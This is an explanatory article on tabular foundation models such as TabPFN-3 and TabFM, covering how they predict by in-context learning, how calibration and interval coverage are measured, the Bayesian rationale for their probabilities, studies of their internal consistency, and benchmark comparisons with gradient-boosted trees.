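# Reliability, calibration and failure modes of tabular foundation models on enterprise data

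## What is a tabular foundation model, and how is its reliability measured?

A tabular foundation model (TFM) is a neural network that fills in a missing column of a table. Its developers pretrain it once on a very large number of other tables, and users then apply it to their own table without further training. For about two decades, the strongest models for this task were gradient-boosted trees, which data scientists fit separately to each table. TFMs have overtaken boosted trees on the standard benchmarks, and companies including SAP and Google offer them to business customers for predicting late payments, customer losses and supplier problems.

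A company that acts on such predictions will set money aside, send a reminder or refuse credit according to how probable the bad outcome looks. It therefore needs the probabilities to be right as well as a high share of correct answers, and the two are measured differently.

### The prediction task

A company might want to know which customers will pay their open invoices late. Its accounting system holds a table with one row per invoice and columns for customer number, country, amount, payment terms and invoice date. Another column, called the target, records whether the payment came late. The target is filled in for invoices from past months but empty for open invoices, and the task is to predict the missing values.

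This task is classification because the target takes one of a fixed set of values (late or on time). Predicting the number of days between due date and payment would be regression, because the target is a number. SAP's tutorial for its own TFM uses regression to predict a shipment's duration from the material, origin, destination and departure date.

A decision tree handles the invoice task with a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns (is the amount above €50,000? is the customer abroad?) that leads to a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so gradient boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds. If past payments came 10 days late on average, the algorithm starts by predicting 10 days for every invoice and computes the errors. Suppose large foreign invoices ran 15 days over that prediction. The first tree outputs 15 for them, and the algorithm adds a fraction of that, say a tenth,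 which raises their prediction to 11.5 days. It then fits the next tree to the remaining errors, and so on. For classification, it converts the final sum into a probability. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations. The number of trees, their depth and the fraction added at each step all affect the result, and someone has to search for good values on each new table. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes this search, together with building useful columns by hand, as countless hours of work. It announces a product meant to remove that work, but few practitioners would dispute that the work exists.

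A TFM makes predictions without a fitting step. The user supplies context rows, which are past invoices with the target filled in, and query rows, which are the open invoices. The network processes both in one forward pass, a single run of computation from input to output, and returns a predictive distribution for each query row, which gives the probabilities of all possible answers. The network's weights, the numbers learned in pretraining, don't change. This is called in-context learning, the same term researchers use when a language model performs a task based on examples in its prompt. When new payments arrive, the company updates the predictions by changing the context rows.

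*TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the German company Prior Labs, describes how one such network makes predictions. The network condenses each row into a single vector, a list of numbers, and weights each context row by comparing its vector with that of the query row. In classification, the final step is a weighted average of the context labels, so if invoices paid late carry 70% of the weight, the predicted probability of late payment is about 0.7. Pretraining, mostly on simulated tables, determines which context rows count as relevant to a query row. In practice, "one pass" usually means several. By default, the successor model, TabPFN-3.5, averages eight passes over differently shuffled copies of the table (*TabPFN-3.5*, Prior Labs, 2026).

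For regression, the form of the predictive distribution varies by model. Kumo Tabular, a family of TFMs from Nvidia, outputs 999 quantiles for each row (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*). A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below with a given probability, so a 0.9 quantile of 25 days means a 90% chance of payment within 25 days of the due date. TabPFN-3.5 instead divides the range of possible values into fixed bins and gives each bin a probability. Some TFMs provide no distribution for regression. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of TFM reliability, could therefore include LimiX-2 and TabFM only in its comparison of single-value predictions. A company using either model would need another method to produce a range for its cash forecast.

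### From a thousand rows to a million

TabPFN, the first model of this kind, appeared in 2022. PFN stands for prior-data fitted network, a network trained on simulated tables so that its output approximates a Bayesian prediction. Each later version accepted larger and messier tables.

| Version | Released | Rows | Columns | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | Classification of clean numerical tables |
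| TabPFN v2 | early 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | Regression, categories, missing values, outliers |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | Larger tables, at the accuracy of an ensemble tuned for four hours |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 | Up to 160 classes, faster prediction |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | Simulated training tables with more high-cardinality and grouped data |

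These limits come from Prior Labs' own reports and are only approximate. The original *TabPFN-2.5* report gave benchmark results for up to 50,000 rows, and the later reports raised the figure to 100,000. *TabPFN-3* claims state-of-the-art results at a million rows only for tables of up to 200 columns, and its limit falls to 100,000 rows at 2,000 columns. A large company can easily have more than a million past invoices, so someone still has to choose which ones go into the context.

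Other groups followed Prior Labs, most of them in 2025 and 2026. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* lists sixteen models, with dates, up to the release of TabICLv2 early that year. TabICL, from 2025, condenses the rows before comparing them, which reduces the compute needed for long tables. *TabICL* reports pretraining on tables of up to 60,000 rows and use on 500,000. The first version handled only classification, and *TabICLv2* adds regression. Mitra, which Amazon released in 2025, was trained on a mix of simulated table types. *LimiX* (2025), from the company Stable AI and Tsinghua University, describes models of the joint distribution of all columns and the pattern of missing cells. LimiX-2 followed in 2026.

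Two families are pretrained on real tables. The Canadian company Layer 6 AI pretrained TabDPT (2024) on 123 real datasets. SAP's ConTextTab (2025) also uses the meaning of words in the table, such as column names, whereas most other TFMs use only numbers and category codes. ConTextTab's open-weight version is named SAP-RPT-1-OSS, according to SAP's *Featured research* page. SAP presented SAP-RPT-1 as a product in November 2025 (The Letter Two, *SAP Unveils RPT-1, a Tabular Model for Enterprise Business Predictions*, 2025) and has since made version 1.6 generally available. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) mentions a newer TFM among the announcements at SAP's developer conference in October.

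The most recent tabular foundation models are Google's TabFM (June 2026), Causilo (September 2026) and Kumo Tabular, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 29 September. Kumo Tabular ranks first on eight benchmarks.

The best evidence that businesses take these models seriously is that SAP, the German maker of business software, bought Prior Labs. SAP agreed to the deal in May 2026, and it closed on 17 July. SAP (2026) committed to investing more than €1 billion over four years in the lab, which continues to operate as an independent entity. SAP did not disclose the purchase price, although Tech.eu's *SAP acquires Prior Labs just 18 months after launch in EUR1B deal* (2026) presents the planned investment as the price. Marchandon's *SAP trims 2026 profit goal, signalling cost of AI push* (2026) reported that SAP lowered its forecast of 2026 operating profit by €100 million, to between €11.8 and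 €12.2 billion, and attributed the cut to its purchases of Prior Labs and a second company, Dremio.

SAP's customers have had access to TabPFN-3.5-Plus, an extended commercial version, since 15 September. SAP (2026) suggests using it to predict cash flow, payment delays and supplier risk. Tech.eu reports that Hitachi uses Prior Labs' technology to prevent train failures and that TD uses it in financial forecasting. Fortune's *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (2026) reported in June that Nvidia had bought Kumo AI, a company with a similar product. Google Cloud offers TabFM as a preview in its BigQuery data warehouse, where users can get predictions with a single SQL statement. Companies can also try the published TabPFN-3.5 weights on their own data for free, but the licence forbids them to use the outputs in commercial decisions without a paid agreement.

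All of this shows that vendors expect demand, and a little of it shows actual use, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the predictions can be trusted. Kurashkin, Tynchenko and colleagues reviewed 98 studies in *The Current Generation of Tabular Foundation Models* and concluded that the independent evidence does not yet match the benchmark claims.

### Measuring class probabilities

To illustrate the main measures, suppose a model gives each of ten invoices a probability of late payment, and the company later records whether each was paid late or on time. The predicted class is the outcome with the higher probability, and the confidence is that probability. If an invoice has a 0.1 probability of late payment, the model therefore predicts "on time" with confidence 0.9.

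| Invoice | Probability of late payment | Outcome | Confidence | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | late | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | late | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | on time | 0.9 | no |
| 4 | 0.1 | on time | 0.9 | yes |
| 5 | 0.1 | on time | 0.9 | yes |
| 6 | 0.6 | late | 0.6 | yes |
| 7 | 0.6 | on time | 0.6 | no |
| 8 | 0.4 | on time | 0.6 | yes |
| 9 | 0.4 | on time | 0.6 | yes |
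| 10 | 0.4 | on time | 0.6 | yes |

**Accuracy** is the share of correct predictions, here 8 out of 10. Seven of the ten customers paid on time, so a rule that predicts "on time" for everybody would score 70%. Accuracy becomes less informative as the bad outcome gets rarer. If 1% of invoices are late, the same rule scores 99% without identifying any of them.

**AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen late invoice has a higher predicted probability of lateness than a randomly chosen punctual one, with ties counting half. The table has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. The late invoice has the higher probability in 17 of them and ties in 3, so the AUC is 18.5 / 21, or 0.88. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so if the model halved all ten of its probabilities,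 the AUC would still be 0.88, even though the probabilities themselves would be badly wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Its usual summary is the **expected calibration error (ECE)**, which is calculated by grouping predictions of similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. The example has two groups of five predictions. At confidence 0.9, the model was right in 4 cases out of 5, a gap of 0.1. At confidence 0.6, it was also right in 4 out of 5, a gap of 0.2.

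ECE = (5/10) × |0.8 − 0.9| + (5/10) × |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

Without the absolute values, most of the error would cancel, because this model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. Its average confidence over all ten invoices (0.75) is close to its overall accuracy (0.80).

Errors still partly cancel within the groups, because the high-confidence group mixes invoices that the model expected to be late with invoices that it expected to be on time. **Classwise ECE** separates them by applying the same calculation to the probability of each class in turn and averaging over the classes. Of the three invoices with a 0.9 probability of late payment, two came late, a gap of 0.23. Of the two at 0.6, one came late (gap 0.1). None of the three at 0.4 came late (gap 0.4), and neither did the two at 0.1 (gap 0.1). The average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.23. The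 figure for "on time" is the same, as it always is with two classes, so the classwise ECE is 0.23, compared with an ordinary ECE of 0.15. Classwise ECE is more relevant for a company that mainly cares about late payers.

Both figures depend on the amount of data and on how cases are grouped. Zhao and colleagues use 15 groups of roughly equal size. Ten invoices are far too few, because with five cases in a group, the observed accuracy can't fall between 0.8 and 1.0, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of at least 0.1 at confidence 0.9. Small test sets generally inflate ECE in this way, so a raw ECE from a few hundred rows needs a margin of error.

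The **Brier score**, which doesn't require grouping predictions, is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. In the ten-invoice example, the squared differences for "late" average 0.185. Zhao and colleagues add up the differences for all classes, which doubles the figure to 0.37 when there are two classes. Other authors count only one class, so Brier scores from different papers may differ by a factor of two. **Log-loss** is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. In the example it is 0.57. Invoice 3 accounts for 40% of the total because it was paid on time and the model had given that outcome a probability of only 0.1. If the probability had been 0.001, the invoice would have contributed 6.9 instead of 2.3. Log-loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors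 can dominate it, while the amount any single row can add to the Brier score is limited.

Both are proper scores: a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a share q of invoices of some kind come late and the model gives them probability p, the expected squared difference is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

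The second term does not depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. The formula also shows why a good Brier score does not prove good calibration. The first term is the calibration error, but the second depends on how well the model separates likely late payers from the rest, so a model that separates them well can get a good score even if it is poorly calibrated.

In a larger example, 200 of 1,000 invoices are late. An overconfident model gives 200 invoices a 99% chance of being late, and 150 of them are. It gives the other 800 a 1% chance, and 50 of them are late. A constant model gives every invoice a 20% chance. A corrected model sorts the invoices as the overconfident one does but uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities, 75% for the first group of 200 and 6.25% for the other 800.

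| Model | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Brier score (both classes) | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.196 | 0.47 |
| Constant | 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.50 |
| Corrected | 90% | 0.84 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.30 |

The overconfident model is accurate but miscalibrated. A treasurer who adds up its probabilities for the 800 "safe" invoices expects 8 late payments and gets 50. The constant model is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which customers to call first. It has the same ECE as the corrected model, and the two differ only in the other four columns. The overconfident and corrected models have the same accuracy and AUC.

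### Measuring predicted numbers

For regression, the counterpart of the Brier score is the **continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)**. Let F(x) be the predicted probability that a payment comes at most x days late, and let y be the actual delay. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In words: for every possible x, ask whether the delay will be at most x days, take the squared error of the predicted probability, and add up the results. If a model gives equal chances to delays of 10 and 20 days and the payment comes after 10, its probability is off by 0.5 over a range of 10 days, so the CRPS is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 days. A bare prediction of 15 days would score 5, because for a single value the CRPS is simply the absolute error. The CRPS is a proper score, lower is better, and it is in the units of the target. To compare tables with different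 units, Zhao and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation of the target in the context rows.

The **coverage** of a prediction interval is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside it. A 90% interval runs from the predicted 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, and should cover about 90% of cases. Coverage should be judged together with interval width, because an interval from zero to a thousand days would contain nearly every payment time. Coverage is also an average, so it can hide groups with low coverage. If 800 domestic invoices have 95% coverage and 200 foreign ones have 70%, the overall figure is exactly 90%. To look for such groups, Zhao and colleagues search half of the test rows for the subgroup with the lowest coverage, considering only subgroups that are defined by one column and contain at least a fifth of the rows. They then measure that subgroup's coverage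 on the other half and call the result worst-slab coverage.

If a model's intervals have the wrong coverage, **conformal prediction** can adjust them. In its simplest form, the company holds back 99 past invoices, predicts their delays and sorts the absolute errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 12 days, the interval for a new invoice is the predicted delay plus or minus 12 days. As long as the new invoice is of the same kind as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the intervals will then be wide.

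Conformalized quantile regression, which Zhao and colleagues use as their baseline, widens or narrows the model's original interval by moving both ends by the same amount. The adjustment is the same for every customer, so those who are hard to predict keep wider intervals than those who are easy to predict. For classification, conformal prediction returns a set of classes. For an invoice, this could be {late}, or {late, on time} if the model cannot separate the two classes at the required level.

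The 99 invoices held back for this guarantee cannot also serve as context rows, which is a drawback when labelled data are scarce. With fewer than nine held-back invoices, a 90% interval would have to be infinitely wide. The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all invoices, so coverage for the foreign invoices in the example above could remain at 70%. The guarantee also assumes that new invoices are of the same kind as the old ones. If customers begin to pay later because credit has become expensive, intervals based on last year's errors will be too narrow, and coverage will drop below 90% even if the model doesn't change.

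## Why should one forward pass give calibrated probabilities?

Conformal prediction uses up labelled rows to correct a model's intervals after the fact. TFM developers argue that their models' probabilities should need little correction, because pretraining pushes the network towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. The mathematics is sound, but whether it applies to a particular company's invoices depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

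### Training on simulated tables

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the training method. It requires a synthetic prior, which is a program that generates random tables, and it repeats five steps:

1. Draw a data-generating process from the prior, for example a random rule that makes payment delay depend on amount and country, plus noise.
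2. Run the process to simulate a table, including the labels.
3. Hide the labels of some rows. These serve as query rows and the others as context rows.
4. Let the network predict the hidden labels and compute its log-loss, which is also called cross-entropy.
5. Change the weights slightly to reduce the loss, discard the table and return to step 1.

The developers train the model on millions of tables and then freeze its weights. *TabPFN* (2022) points out that they have to train it only once for a given prior.

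In *TabPFN-3*, the data-generating process is a structural causal model. The program picks the number of rows and columns and draws a graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. It gives random values to variables with no causes, then computes each remaining variable from its causes with a randomly chosen function and some noise. Finally, it picks some variables as columns and one as the target. One simulated table might resemble an invoice table in which a customer's cash position affects both order size and payment delay but is not a column. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens of simulated data and no real tables.

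The network never sees the process behind a table, only the context rows, and many processes could have produced those rows. The best prediction averages over all of them. This average is the **posterior predictive distribution**:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

Here D is the context rows, x is the known columns of the query row, y is its label and t is a process. By Bayes' rule, p(t | D) is proportional to the prior probability of t times the probability that t would produce the labels in D. Processes that fit the context rows well therefore get more weight.

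To see why the training loss leads there, imagine collecting all simulated cases with the same context rows and the same query row. Different processes generated them, so their hidden labels differ, and label y turns up with frequency p(y | x, D). The network receives identical input each time and has to give one answer for all of them. Log-loss is a proper score, so the answer with the lowest expected loss is exactly that frequency. If q is the network's output, the result of Müller and colleagues amounts to

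expected loss = (a constant) + average KL( p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The constant is the randomness that no model could remove. None of the five training steps applies Bayes' rule or evaluates the integral. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) gives the same proof and cautions that the result identifies the best possible function for any architecture but does not show that a given network can represent or learn it.

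### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose the prior generates coins whose bias is equally likely to be anything from always tails to always heads. Each simulated table has four flips of one coin. The network sees three and predicts the fourth.

| Heads in three flips | Share of the mint's coins | Fourth flip is heads (mint's coins) | Fourth flip is heads (fair coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 50% |
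| 1 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 50% |

The third column is the posterior predictive distribution. After k heads in n flips, the formula above gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), so two heads in three flips give 3/5, or 0.6. A network that output the observed frequency, 2/3, would have an expected log-loss of 0.683 on these cases, compared with 0.673 for a network that output 0.6. Training therefore moves the output towards 0.6.

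A network that has learned the third column is perfectly calibrated on the mint's coins, but not on a set of only fair coins. A quarter of fair coins show three heads or three tails, and the network then predicts with confidence 0.8. For the other three quarters, its confidence is 0.6. It is right half the time in both cases, so the ECE is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.15.

Fair coins fall within this prior, since the mint makes plenty of nearly fair coins. But the argument covers only average calibration over all the tables that the prior generates, and a company has one table. A larger context helps: with 100 flips instead of three, the ECE on fair coins drops to about 0.04. But if the mint made only coins with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6, the prediction would never exceed 0.6, however many flips were in the context, even for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

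The coin also shows that a predictive distribution leaves out how uncertain the underlying probability is. Two heads in three flips and 179 heads in 298 flips both give a prediction of exactly 0.6, but the 95% range for the coin's bias is 0.19 to 0.93 in the small sample and about 0.54 to 0.65 in the large one. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, point out that PFNs in general provide no uncertainty for means, quantiles and similar quantities. A credit manager who reads "60% risk of late payment" can't tell from that number whether it is based on three similar invoices or three hundred.

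### How TabPFN-3 turns context rows into class probabilities

Coins have no columns. For an invoice, the network must also work out which context rows are informative about the query row. TabPFN-3 first combines each column with two others into groups of three, converts the values in each group into a vector and adds the label to the vectors of the context rows. Three stages follow:

- **Column embedding.** The network processes each column of grouped values separately, across all rows, so that an amount of €50,000 is represented relative to the other amounts in this table. Comparing every row with every other would be too slow for a million rows, so the network summarises the column in 128 learned vectors and compares each row with those.
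- **Row compression.** Within each row, attention (a learned weighted averaging of vectors) mixes information from the different columns and condenses it into one vector of fixed length.
- **In-context stage.** Context rows exchange information with one another, again by attention. Query rows take information from context rows.

The decoder then computes the weighted average of the context labels:

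p = (1/H) Σₕ Σₙ αₙ⁽ʰ⁾ yₙ, with αₙ⁽ʰ⁾ = softmaxₙ( q⁽ʰ⁾ · kₙ⁽ʰ⁾ / √d )

Here yₙ is the label of context row n, coded as 1 for its class and 0 for the others. The vectors q and k, each of length d, are learned projections of the query row and the context row, and their dot product is large when the network treats the rows as similar. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the total, so the weights add up to 1. The decoder runs this calculation in H parallel heads, each with its own projections, and averages the results.

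Suppose there is one head and three context rows, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first and last rows are invoices that were paid late and the middle one was paid on time, the predicted probability of late payment is about 0.76.

This formula does not guarantee that 76% of such invoices will be late, because any weights would produce numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. By the argument above, only training can make those numbers good probabilities. In the decoder, a class's probability also depends on having context rows with that label, which matters for rare outcomes. *TabPFN-3* lists temperature scaling, which makes all predictions more or less extreme by one adjustable factor, as an optional step. Users would not need it if the argument held exactly on their tables.

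### How the networks predict numbers

For a numerical target, most TFMs turn regression into classification. Müller and colleagues divided the target's range into bins that each had the same probability under the prior, and trained the network to predict the bin. Where the target had no natural limits, they replaced the outermost bins with smooth tails. With enough bins, this method can approximate practically any continuous distribution. The network predicted smooth distributions even though it had no information about which bins were neighbours.

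Suppose a model gives an invoice a 50% chance of being 0 to 5 days late, 30% for 5 to 10 days, 15% for 10 to 20 days and 5% for 20 to 40 days. The first two bins add up to 80%. The 0.9 quantile needs 10 of the 15 points in the third bin, so it lies two thirds of the way through that bin, at 16.7 days. TabPFN-3 gets any quantile this way from one forward pass. Models that output quantiles directly, such as TabICLv2, don't need the bins.

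### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to a company's invoices only if the prior gives enough weight to tables like them. Nobody can look this up, because the prior is a program that draws random graphs and functions, not a list of tables and their probabilities. Developers adjust the prior when tests expose a weakness. For example, TabPFN-2.5 struggled with high-frequency oscillations, so Prior Labs changed the functions in TabPFN-3's prior. A benchmark result is therefore better evidence about the prior than any theorem. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) also uses empirical checks, on the grounds that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well its prior matches the data. For models pretrained on real tables, such as TabDPT, the question is whether the pretraining datasets give enough weight to tables like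 the company's.

As with conformal prediction, context and query rows must also come from the same process. They do in the basic training procedure, as *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) notes in its description of the loss. Once payment behaviour changes, the posterior predictive distribution given last year's invoices still describes the old behaviour. Prior Labs has loosened this assumption by simulating some changes. TabPFN-3's prior includes tables that evolve over time and query rows outside the range of the context, and the prior of *TabPFN-3.5* includes query rows from new groups. This training gives some reason to expect calibration under the simulated kinds of change, but calibration under real changes has to be tested.

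Finally, the network must have learned its target well. The evidence that it does is fairly good, at least in simple settings where researchers can compute the exact answer. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on data from a Gaussian process, a model of smooth random functions whose posterior predictive distribution has a known formula. The network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the fit improved with more training tables. *Universal priors* (2026) found that a pretrained transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator on a different problem with a simple prior.

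*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It constructs weights with which each attention layer performs one step of an iterative solver for the mean and variance of a Gaussian process. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and a small final network converts the mean and variance into bin probabilities. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

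They also found that the solver's error grows with the number of context rows, so tables much longer than those in pretraining are harder. This matters in practice because TabPFN v2 was pretrained on tables of at most 2,048 rows, and users give it up to 10,000. When Kang and colleagues compared a PFN with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento, the two agreed closely except in areas with no nearby sales. Predictions in those areas depend most on the prior, and a buyer would most want a reliable interval there.

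### Do the predictions obey the rules of probability?

For commercial models, nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive distribution, so direct comparison is impossible. But researchers can ask a model for the same probability in two ways and see whether the answers match. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, did this with a table of wines. They had TabPFN-3 predict a wine's quality rating with the colour column removed. Then they had it predict the probability that the wine is red, predict quality under the assumption that it is red and again that it is white, and averaged:

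p(quality) = p(quality | red) p(red) + p(quality | white) p(white)

By the law of total probability, the two results should be equal, but they differed visibly. A stricter test is whether the joint distribution of two columns depends on the order of prediction. Predicting colour and then quality given colour should produce the same joint probabilities as predicting quality and then colour given quality.

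Klötergens and colleagues ran both tests on ten classification and seven regression datasets. Every model failed both tests on every dataset on which they ran it. They measured the gap between the two answers by total variation distance, the largest difference between the answers' probabilities for any one event. In classification, TabPFN-3's average gap ranged across datasets from 0.6 to 5.1 percentage points on the total-probability test and from 1.7 to 6.3 on the order test. TabFM was the most consistent classifier, with average gaps of 0.1 to 3.1 points on the total-probability test and 0.4 to 5.9 on the order test. The largest gap on a single row was 66 points for TabPFN-3, on a wine, and 76 for TabFM, on a diamond. A 66-point gap means that at least one of the two answers is at least 33 points from the truth.

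The gaps were larger in regression. TabPFN-3's gap averaged 1.6 to 10.3 points on the total-probability test. TabICLv2's averaged 16 to 48 points on the order test, although that test's finer grid of values makes its gaps look worse by comparison.

These violations count less against the Bayesian reading than they first appear to. The true distribution of the data satisfies both rules, so a violation proves that the model's answers contain errors. But an exact Bayesian prediction from a limited number of rows might violate them too, because the two ways of asking use different contexts. Removing the colour column from the context discards information that could help show how the other columns relate to quality. Klötergens and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are stricter than the classical ones, which hold the context fixed, and explain that current TFMs cannot make the predictions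 needed to test the classical rules. However, the discarded information should matter less as the context grows, and it seems unlikely to explain a 66-point gap.

The more likely cause is that the training loss scores each prediction separately and does not penalize contradictions between predictions. Training on all columns in turn does not seem to fix this, since TabDPT was trained that way and was among the less consistent models on the order test. The study also found no strong link between a model's consistency and its accuracy, so a high benchmark rank does not guarantee consistent predictions.

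A company meets this contradiction when a value is missing. If a new invoice lacks its payment terms, an analyst could drop that column from the table, or predict the missing terms and average over the possibilities. Both approaches are reasonable, but they give different probabilities of late payment. The problem also affects methods that compute further statistics from a TFM's predictions. *TabMGP* (2025), for example, derives the uncertainty about quantities such as a mean from repeated TabPFN predictions, treating TabPFN as approximately Bayesian. It relies on a related but different consistency property, which Klötergens and colleagues argue its users would have to check.

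### Does the order of the table matter?

Whether an export lists country before amount is irrelevant to who pays late, and so is whether "late" is coded as class 0 or class 1. A Bayesian prediction would not depend on either. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) shuffled 49 classification datasets and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same.

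| Model | Rows reordered | Columns reordered | Class labels reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 100% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |

At 98.2% agreement, reordering the columns would change about 180 predictions for a company with 10,000 open invoices. Most of these are probably borderline cases. But the test records only changes of class, so a probability that moved from 0.55 to 0.95 would count as agreement.

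The gap between TabPFN v2's best and worst accuracy over 15 trials was 8 percentage points on the worst dataset and 2.7 points on the median dataset. The trials appear to combine three column orders with five random splits of the data. If so, part of the gap comes from the splits rather than from column order.

This defect is easy to reduce, unlike the contradictions between columns. TabPFN-3.5 reduces it by averaging over shuffled copies of the table. Amazon's Mitra treats columns as an unordered set, and its predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on average when Biloš and colleagues reordered rows or columns. They also removed the sensitivity to class labels, without reducing accuracy, by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class. TabPFN-3's newer decoder treats all classes alike, but an earlier part of the network still attaches a learned vector to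 each class number, so some sensitivity may remain.

### What the networks compute

Biloš and colleagues also looked for simple rules that reproduce the models' predictions. TabPFN v2 behaves much as if it took a vote among context rows, weighted by the attention in one late layer. The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When the researchers made that layer's attention uniform, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged the context rows of each class into a prototype and chose the class with the nearest prototype. This rule reaches 85.4% accuracy, compared with the model's 86.4%. Applying either model's rule to the other lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 points.

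A model that predicts by voting can still be Bayesian. For a Gaussian process, the exact posterior mean is itself a weighted sum of the context labels. But the weights have to be right, and the voting mechanism suggests one way they could go wrong. When the researchers flipped the labels of the context rows closest on average to all others, TabPFN v2 lost 3.9 points of accuracy. They regard this as a weakness of the voting rule, because a small neural network retrained on the same corrupted rows lost only 2.8. But XGBoost lost 4.8, so boosted trees were no safer against this kind of mislabelling.

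It is less clear why the networks need so many layers. If each layer carried out one step of a solver, as in the construction by Kang and colleagues, removing layers should make the predictions worse. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the transformer layers in eight TFMs with a single linear map and measured the change in AUC on 163 datasets. The median loss was at most 0.002. AUC doesn't measure calibration, but they also compared the output distributions before and after. In models that, like TabPFN-3, compress each row to one vector, they could replace 52% to 70% of the layers while keeping the average KL divergence from the original predictions below 0.01. On these datasets, a linear map could therefore do nearly everything the replaced layers did to refine the probabilities.

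## Do these models beat gradient-boosted trees?

Tabular foundation models (TFMs) usually beat gradient-boosted trees on tables of up to about 100,000 rows, provided the query rows are a random sample from the same source as the context rows. They do worse on larger tables and on groups absent from the context, such as new customers, though in those cases their strongest rivals are mostly tuned neural networks, not boosted trees. The evidence comes mainly from two public leaderboards, TabArena and BeyondArena, both maintained by people who develop TFMs.

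### How TabArena compares models

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) argued in *TabArena* that earlier benchmarks went stale because nobody corrected their flaws or added new models. They set up a leaderboard with a permanent team of maintainers and selected its 51 datasets by hand, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. Papernotes' summary of the work, also titled *TabArena*, reports that there were 1,053 candidate datasets.

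TabArena repeatedly sets aside a random third of each dataset's rows as query rows and gives the model the rest, for a total of 816 splits across all datasets. The score is AUC for binary classification, log-loss for multiclass classification, and root mean squared error for regression.

TabArena turns these scores into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each split counts as a game between every pair of models, and the better score wins. A statistical fit then finds the ratings that best explain the wins and losses. A model rated d points above another should win this share of the splits:

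1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win on 64% of splits, and one with a 400-point lead on 91%. The scale is fixed by setting the rating of a random forest with default settings to 1000. A random forest averages the predictions of many separately grown trees.

Boosted trees enter the leaderboard in three versions. The first uses default settings. For the tuned version, the benchmark tries many random settings and keeps the one that does best on held-out rows. The "tuned and ensembled" version combines the predictions from several of those settings. TFMs normally enter with default settings only. These are some of the results in the September report on *TabPFN-3.5*:

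| Model | Version | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | default | 1866 | 7.0% |
| TabFM | default | 1780 | 6.1% |
| TabICLv2 | default | 1565 | 11.8% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM | tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost | tuned and ensembled | 1394 | 16.1% |
| CatBoost | default | 1355 | 16.9% |
| XGBoost | tuned and ensembled | 1352 | 17.1% |
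| XGBoost | default | 1203 | 20.1% |

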